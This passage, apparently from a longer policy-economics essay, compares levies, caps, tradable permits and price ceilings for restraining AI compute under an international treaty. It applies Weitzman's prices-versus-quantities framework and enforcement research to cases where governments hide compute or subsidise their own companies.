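In the last row, the cap restrains the company no more than the offset levy does. Inspectors would also have less accurate information under the cap, because they would see 40 units when the company was using 70.

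Fixed penalties showed the same weakness in laboratory markets. In *Tying enforcement to prices in emissions markets* (2019), participants traded emission permits while the expected penalty for each violation stayed the same. They committed significant violations when a shock made emissions more expensive to cut. A compute subsidy works like such a shock because it makes each unit of compute more costly to give up.

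One remedy is to tie the fine to the price of a permit, which *Enforcement and price controls in emissions trading* recommends to stop cost shocks from making enforcement more expensive. If inspectors find one hidden unit in ten and the fine is 12 times the permit price, the expected fine for hiding a unit is 1.2 times the permit price. A subsidy that raises the permit price to $70 therefore raises the expected fine to $84. However, the rule needs a market price. A country with one large AI company would have no rival bidders for its permits, and the government could sell them to the company at whatever price suited both.

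### The extra check on a levy

Supporters of caps could argue that a levy on compute needs every check that a cap needs, plus a check on subsidies. For a levy on each unit, inspectors would have to count declared compute and search for hidden compute, since a company pays no levy on what it hides. They would also have to compare the count with tax receipts and look for aid that lowered the effective price. A cap on total use would require only the count and the search.

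The argument works when the levy and the cap apply to the same thing, but not for every pairing. A cap on individual training runs requires inspectors to know which computation belongs to which model, while a levy on every operation does not. A levy on new chips, collected at the factory, doesn't require anyone to search for old ones, but a cap on a country's total stock of chips does.

A levy on revenue or tokens relies on different records. Tax officials could check a company's sales against its customers' payments without entering a data center. But such a levy would not fall on a model in training, as described earlier, so these easier checks would verify restraint in the sale and use of AI rather than in its training.

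Another reply is that an offset levy gives companies little reason to hide anything. Under a $40 levy with no subsidy, hiding a unit saves $40. If the government pays $30 back on each declared unit, hiding saves only $10, and even a small risk of a fine would make the company declare everything. The search for hidden compute would then matter less, but only because the levy had already lost most of its effect. Inspectors would get an honest count of 70 units, which would be useful if the treaty used it, for example to raise the levy when use exceeded a benchmark.

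Lax national enforcement weakens levies and caps alike. Use reaches 70 whether a tax agency fails to collect $30 on each unit or a regulator overlooks 30 units above the cap. The EU's carbon market has a common cap, but national authorities enforce it. *Policing carbon markets*, by Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans, examined enforcement by up to 31 national regulators and found that 98.8 percent of installations had complied since 2006, according to official data. The rest should have paid about €13 billion in fines, but the authorities seem to have collected only €2.1 billion. Companies can evidently comply even when governments are poor at collecting fines, though few of these companies were competing in what their governments considered a race for national power.

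Evasion of a levy could also raise compute use by companies that never cheat. In *How Do Tax Evasion Opportunities Affect Prices?*, Doerrenberg and Duncan (2025) ran experiments in which people traded a fictitious good and sellers owed a tax on each unit. Prices were lower in markets where sellers could evade the tax. A cloud provider that underpaid a compute levy might also charge less, and its honest customers would then rent more chips.

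Wiener doubted that a tax would reduce the need for measurement. He expected countries to judge each other's compliance with either a greenhouse gas tax or a permit system by national emissions inventories, the official estimates of what each country emits. Compute has no comparable inventory. If the parties had to create one to check a levy, they would have most of what they needed to check a cap on total use.

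### Weitzman's rule for choosing between prices and quantities

A levy that is harder to verify than a cap could still be the better choice if it worked better when governments complied. Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* compares taxes and caps when a regulator doesn't know how much restraint will cost, and so may set either one at the wrong level.

Let B be the benefit of restraint, which here means the harm avoided when companies give up compute, and let C be the cost to them of giving it up. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

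Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²)

Δ is the expected gain from choosing the levy instead of the cap when each is set in advance at its best level. σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, which measures how widely the cost of giving up one more unit may differ from the regulator's estimate. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises as companies give up more, and it is positive. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of giving up one more unit changes. It is zero or negative because the first units given up usually prevent the most harm.

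Prices do better when C″ is larger than the size of B″. In the example, each further unit given up costs the company $1 more than the one before, so C″ is 1. Every unit of compute does the same $40 of harm, so B″ is 0. Suppose compute is equally likely to be worth $10 more or $10 less per unit than expected. Then σ² is 100 and Δ is $50.

Under the $40 levy, the company uses 50 units if compute is worth more than expected and 30 if it is worth less. Both quantities are the best for the world, because the next unit is worth exactly its production cost plus the harm it does. Under the cap, the company uses 40 units in both cases. The loss is $50 in each, because the cap blocks units worth having when compute is worth more and allows units not worth having when it is worth less.

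The cap does better if harm rises steeply with use. Suppose each unit does $3 more harm than the one before, so B″ is −3, and the fortieth still does $40. Δ is then −$100. When compute turns out to be valuable, use rises to 50 units under the levy, and one more unit would do $70 of harm.

The slopes alone may not determine which instrument is better, even when everyone obeys the rules. According to *Prices vs. quantities with endogenous cost structure*, companies adapt their cost structures to the instrument, and under a price they choose ones that make the outcome fluctuate more. An AI developer that expected a levy might sign flexible contracts for chips so it could expand quickly whenever compute became more valuable. A permit for a fixed amount of compute would give it less reason to pay for that flexibility.

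### How offsetting changes the comparison

*Prices vs. Quantities with fiscal cushioning* (Rohling and Ohndorf, 2012) extends Weitzman's comparison to international agreements that governments may undermine. Much like the argument about the extra check, it starts from the premise that a country can misreport its pollution under either instrument, but that only a tax also lets it cancel the incentive through its own fiscal policy.

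They find that the choice then depends on the level of the marginal benefit and the variance of costs, as well as on how fast the marginal benefit changes. In Weitzman's formula, more variance increases the magnitude of Δ but cannot change which instrument is better. Rohling and Ohndorf show that the risk of offsetting can make quantities strictly preferable, and in that case the slopes no longer affect the choice.

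A simplified calculation, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose the government returns s dollars of the levy on each unit, whatever the cost of restraint turns out to be. Use is then always s ÷ C″ units higher than the treaty intended. Subtracting the resulting loss from Weitzman's advantage gives

Δ = [σ²(B″ + C″) − s²(C″ − B″)] ÷ (2C″²)

Because B″ is never positive, C″ − B″ is at least as large as B″ + C″. So if s is larger than σ, the loss from offsetting exceeds any possible advantage of the levy, and the cap is better whatever the slopes are. If s is smaller than σ, which policy is better still depends on the slopes.

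The level of the marginal benefit affects the comparison through s. The agreed levy equals the harm that one unit of restraint prevents, so when that harm is larger, the levy is higher and a government has more to cancel. Greater variance in costs instead favors the levy, because its flexibility is worth more when costs are hard to predict.

When compute is worth $10 a unit more or less than expected, the $30 subsidy turns the levy's $50 advantage over the cap into a $400 disadvantage. With that subsidy, the levy would do better than the cap only if the value of compute typically differed from the forecast by more than $30 a unit. Even if the chance of the subsidy were only one in four, the cap would do better by $62.50 on average.

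All of this assumes that the cap holds. If companies hid 30 units under it, the loss would be $450, the same as the loss from the $30 subsidy. The two losses would cancel, so the levy would again have its original $50 advantage.

Rohling and Ohndorf also ran their model with data from international climate policy, and the results support the possibility that quantities do better. Economists who apply Weitzman's rule to climate change have usually favored taxes, because one year's emissions add so little to the carbon dioxide already in the air that the harm per ton hardly changes with the year's total. In the working paper that preceded the article, Rohling and Ohndorf (2010) conclude that quantity limits "might well be preferable" for climate policy. Both the working paper and the article assume that countries enforce quantities more strictly than prices, so the results are not evidence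 that they do.

### Weak enforcement without offsetting

The economist Juan-Pablo Montero had earlier studied taxes and quotas that the authorities can't fully enforce. Montero (1999) shows that a tax or quota designed for perfect enforcement is always inefficient when enforcement is incomplete, so the regulator should allow for evasion in advance. The published version, *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement* (Montero 2002), finds that taxes and quotas work equally well under incomplete enforcement if the regulator knows the costs and benefits for certain. Uncertainty makes quotas relatively more attractive.

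Evasion gives a cap some of a levy's main advantage by making it more flexible. Suppose a company faces a cap of 40 units and an expected penalty of $40 for each hidden unit, and a discovery makes compute worth $30 more per unit. The company would hide 30 units and use 70 in total, the same amount it would use under a $40 levy. If every unit does the same harm, 70 is also the best quantity for the world.

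For dangerous AI, this benefit is doubtful, because the additional 30 units would run at sites no inspector had seen, just after compute had become more powerful. Rohling and Ohndorf add the possibility that a government works against its own tax, which Montero's result does not depend on. This possibility strengthens the case for quantities for a different reason.

*Prices vs. quantities for Self-enforcing Agreements*, by contrast, concludes that a price agreement is better than a quantity agreement. In its model of repeated climate agreements, countries comply because they fear what the others will do if they stop. The price agreement taxes emissions and subsidizes investment in green technology. If one government breaks the agreement, companies elsewhere are free to change their investments, which makes the punishment stronger than under a quantity agreement.

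That advantage depends on inspectors being able to detect the offset, since a government that offsets a levy covertly hopes to avoid any punishment, however strong. The conclusion also depends on investments in technology that reduces emissions. AI has no obvious equivalent, since more efficient chips and algorithms would make each unit of compute more capable.

### Which assumptions hold for AI

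Weitzman's rule depends most on how harm grows with compute, which is disputed for AI. Some harms, such as pollution from the power plants that supply data centers, grow roughly in proportion to compute, which favors a levy. If a training run above some size could produce a system that nobody can control, harm would jump at that size, which favors a cap on the size of runs. People who support the same treaty might disagree about whether to use a levy or a cap because they fear different harms.

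The cost of restraint is hard to predict, since officials in Georgia could not even foresee how much equipment data centers would buy within a year. Such large errors make a levy's flexibility more valuable, provided the government does not offset the levy.

Weitzman's formula also assumes that surprises about cost and harm are unrelated. In AI they probably go together, because a discovery that makes compute more valuable to companies may also let the same amount of compute train a more dangerous model. Suppose compute becomes worth $10 more a unit and each unit also does $10 more harm. The best quantity is still 40 units, so the cap would be exactly right, even though every unit does the same harm as the next. Under the $40 levy, the company would use 50. The economist Robert Stavins analyzed this kind of correlation for environmental policy in 1996 and found that it can make a quantity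 limit better where Weitzman's formula recommends a price.

The rule also assumes that companies weigh the value of one more unit against its price. A company that spends every available dollar to outrank its rivals does not make this comparison, so even a lump-sum refund would undo a levy on it. A permit would limit such a company no matter how much money it had.

Rohling and Ohndorf's central assumption is that countries enforce caps more strictly than levies. This is plausible for large data centers, less plausible for sites too small for satellites to find, and least plausible for a cap on single training runs.

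Weitzman compares a price and a quantity that stay fixed while circumstances change. If the parties could revise the levy or the cap every few months, neither would stay badly set for long, and the difference between them would shrink. Offsetting would remain a problem, since a government could revise its subsidies just as often.

### Tradable compute permits

A government that caps compute has to decide who may use it. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) proposes a market in permits for large training runs. A regulator would define which runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and issue permits that developers could trade. Random audits and rising penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion, without anyone having to watch every run.

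Christoph argues that compute is easy to regulate because cloud companies already meter and bill it, although this doesn't help with developers that own their data centers. He acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold.

The permits would also be weighted by risk, so a developer would need fewer permits per unit of compute if it did well in independent safety evaluations and more if it did badly. This would reward spending on safety, but it would also give governments a new way to weaken the cap. If a national evaluator gave the company in the example a multiplier of 0.57, its 40 permits would cover 70 units. This would have the same effect as the $30 subsidy at no cost to the government, and a foreign inspector who objected would have to dispute a judgment about safety.

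Also limiting unweighted compute would prevent this. The regulator could issue fewer permits as the average multiplier fell, so the company with a multiplier of 0.57 would get about 23 permits instead of 40. Safer developers could still gain an advantage over riskier ones, but the country's total would stay at 40 units.

Permits that cover only training would leave out a great deal of compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day and uses an average of roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP per prompt. That comes to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, close to what the paper expects the largest training runs to need. A company could move chips between training and inference, so an inspector checking the training total would have to watch both.

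Bornstein and Bedi propose a trading system for a different purpose: making AI more efficient, so that it produces fewer emissions and so that universities and small companies can compete. Under the cap-and-trade system they describe, companies receive an annual allowance, can sell what they do not need, and face harsh penalties if they exceed the allowances they hold. They report that the leading carbon markets give away most allowances to discourage companies from moving abroad.

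Under grandfathering, each company receives a fraction of what it used in the past:

allowance = γ × past use

If γ is 0.9, a company that used 100 units gets 90. If the regulator updated the figure for past use every year, the total would fall by 10 percent annually. To cancel the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, γ would have to be about 0.35.

Under benchmarking, a company's allowance depends on how much it produces, which has no limit, and on how much pollution the regulator considers reasonable per unit of output. Suppose the benchmark for an AI company were one unit of compute per million tokens. A company that sold twice as many tokens would receive twice the allowance, so the benchmark would limit compute per token but not total compute. A regulator can also multiply the allowance by an assistance factor, which may be above 1 for companies it wants to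 protect. To limit total compute, the parties would need a fixed total that no company's output or assistance factor could raise.

Efficiency is an ambiguous goal for a restraint treaty. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find methods that need far less compute, and they take this as evidence that mild incentives could make the whole industry more efficient. But if scarcity speeds up algorithmic progress, a cap would also lose its effect faster. This counts against the earlier suggestion that a cap might slow such progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. Both effects are plausible, and one country's experience under export controls can't show which would be larger.

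If companies could trade permits across borders, subsidies would affect which country used the compute. Suppose four countries like the one in the example share a cap of 160 units, and one of them pays its company a subsidy of $30 a unit. The permit price rises from $40 to $47.50. The subsidized company's use grows from 40 to 62.5 units, and the other three companies' use drops to 32.5 units each. World use and the harm it does stay the same.

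The subsidizing country pays about $1,069 for the additional 22.5 permits. The extra compute is worth only about $647 to its company after production costs, so the country as a whole loses more than $400. A government that only wanted the largest profit would not do this, but one that wanted its national AI champion to lead the world might think it worth the loss. Its rivals might then respond with subsidies of their own. A treaty could stop such a contest by limiting how many permits any country may buy.

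### A cap with a price ceiling

A strict cap can become very expensive when demand for compute rises. To prevent this, regulators can add a price ceiling by promising to sell extra permits at a fixed price. The cap then limits compute until the permit price reaches the ceiling, after which companies can buy as many permits as they want at that price.

Suppose the ceiling in the example is $50. If a discovery makes compute worth $30 more a unit, the permit price would rise to $70 under a strict cap. With the ceiling, it stops at $50, and the company buys 20 extra permits and uses 60 units. The trouble is that a subsidy has the same effect as a discovery:

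| Subsidy per unit | Permit price, strict cap | Use, strict cap | Permit price, $50 ceiling | Use, $50 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | 40 | $40 | 40 |
| $10 | $50 | 40 | $50 | 40 |
| $30 | $70 | 40 | $50 | 60 |
| $40 | $80 | 40 | $50 | 70 |

The first $10 of subsidy only pushes the permit price up to the ceiling. Every further dollar raises use by one unit, as it would under a levy. A government that sold the extra permits itself would want to reach 70 units, its preferred quantity in the original example, and could do so by raising the subsidy to $40.

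A ceiling on the permit price makes hiding compute less attractive. No company would accept an expected penalty above $50 to avoid buying a $50 permit, however large the subsidy. Under the strict cap, the $30 subsidy raised the gain from hiding to $70. Negotiators who added a ceiling would therefore need less severe penalties for hidden compute, but they would have to look for subsidies again.

They could avoid much of that work by deciding who receives the money for the extra permits. If an international agency sold them and put the proceeds in a common fund, an additional unit would cost the country $80, made up of $50 for the permit, $20 for production and $10 for harm at home. The company's forty-first unit is worth only $60, so the government would lose money by subsidizing it.

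The parties could also limit the number of extra permits. With a reserve of 10, the country could never legally use more than 50 units, and any further subsidy would raise the permit price as it does under a strict cap. However, even a small reserve might be too large for a cap on the size of a single training run, because if models became dangerous at that limit, extra permits would let a company pay to exceed it.
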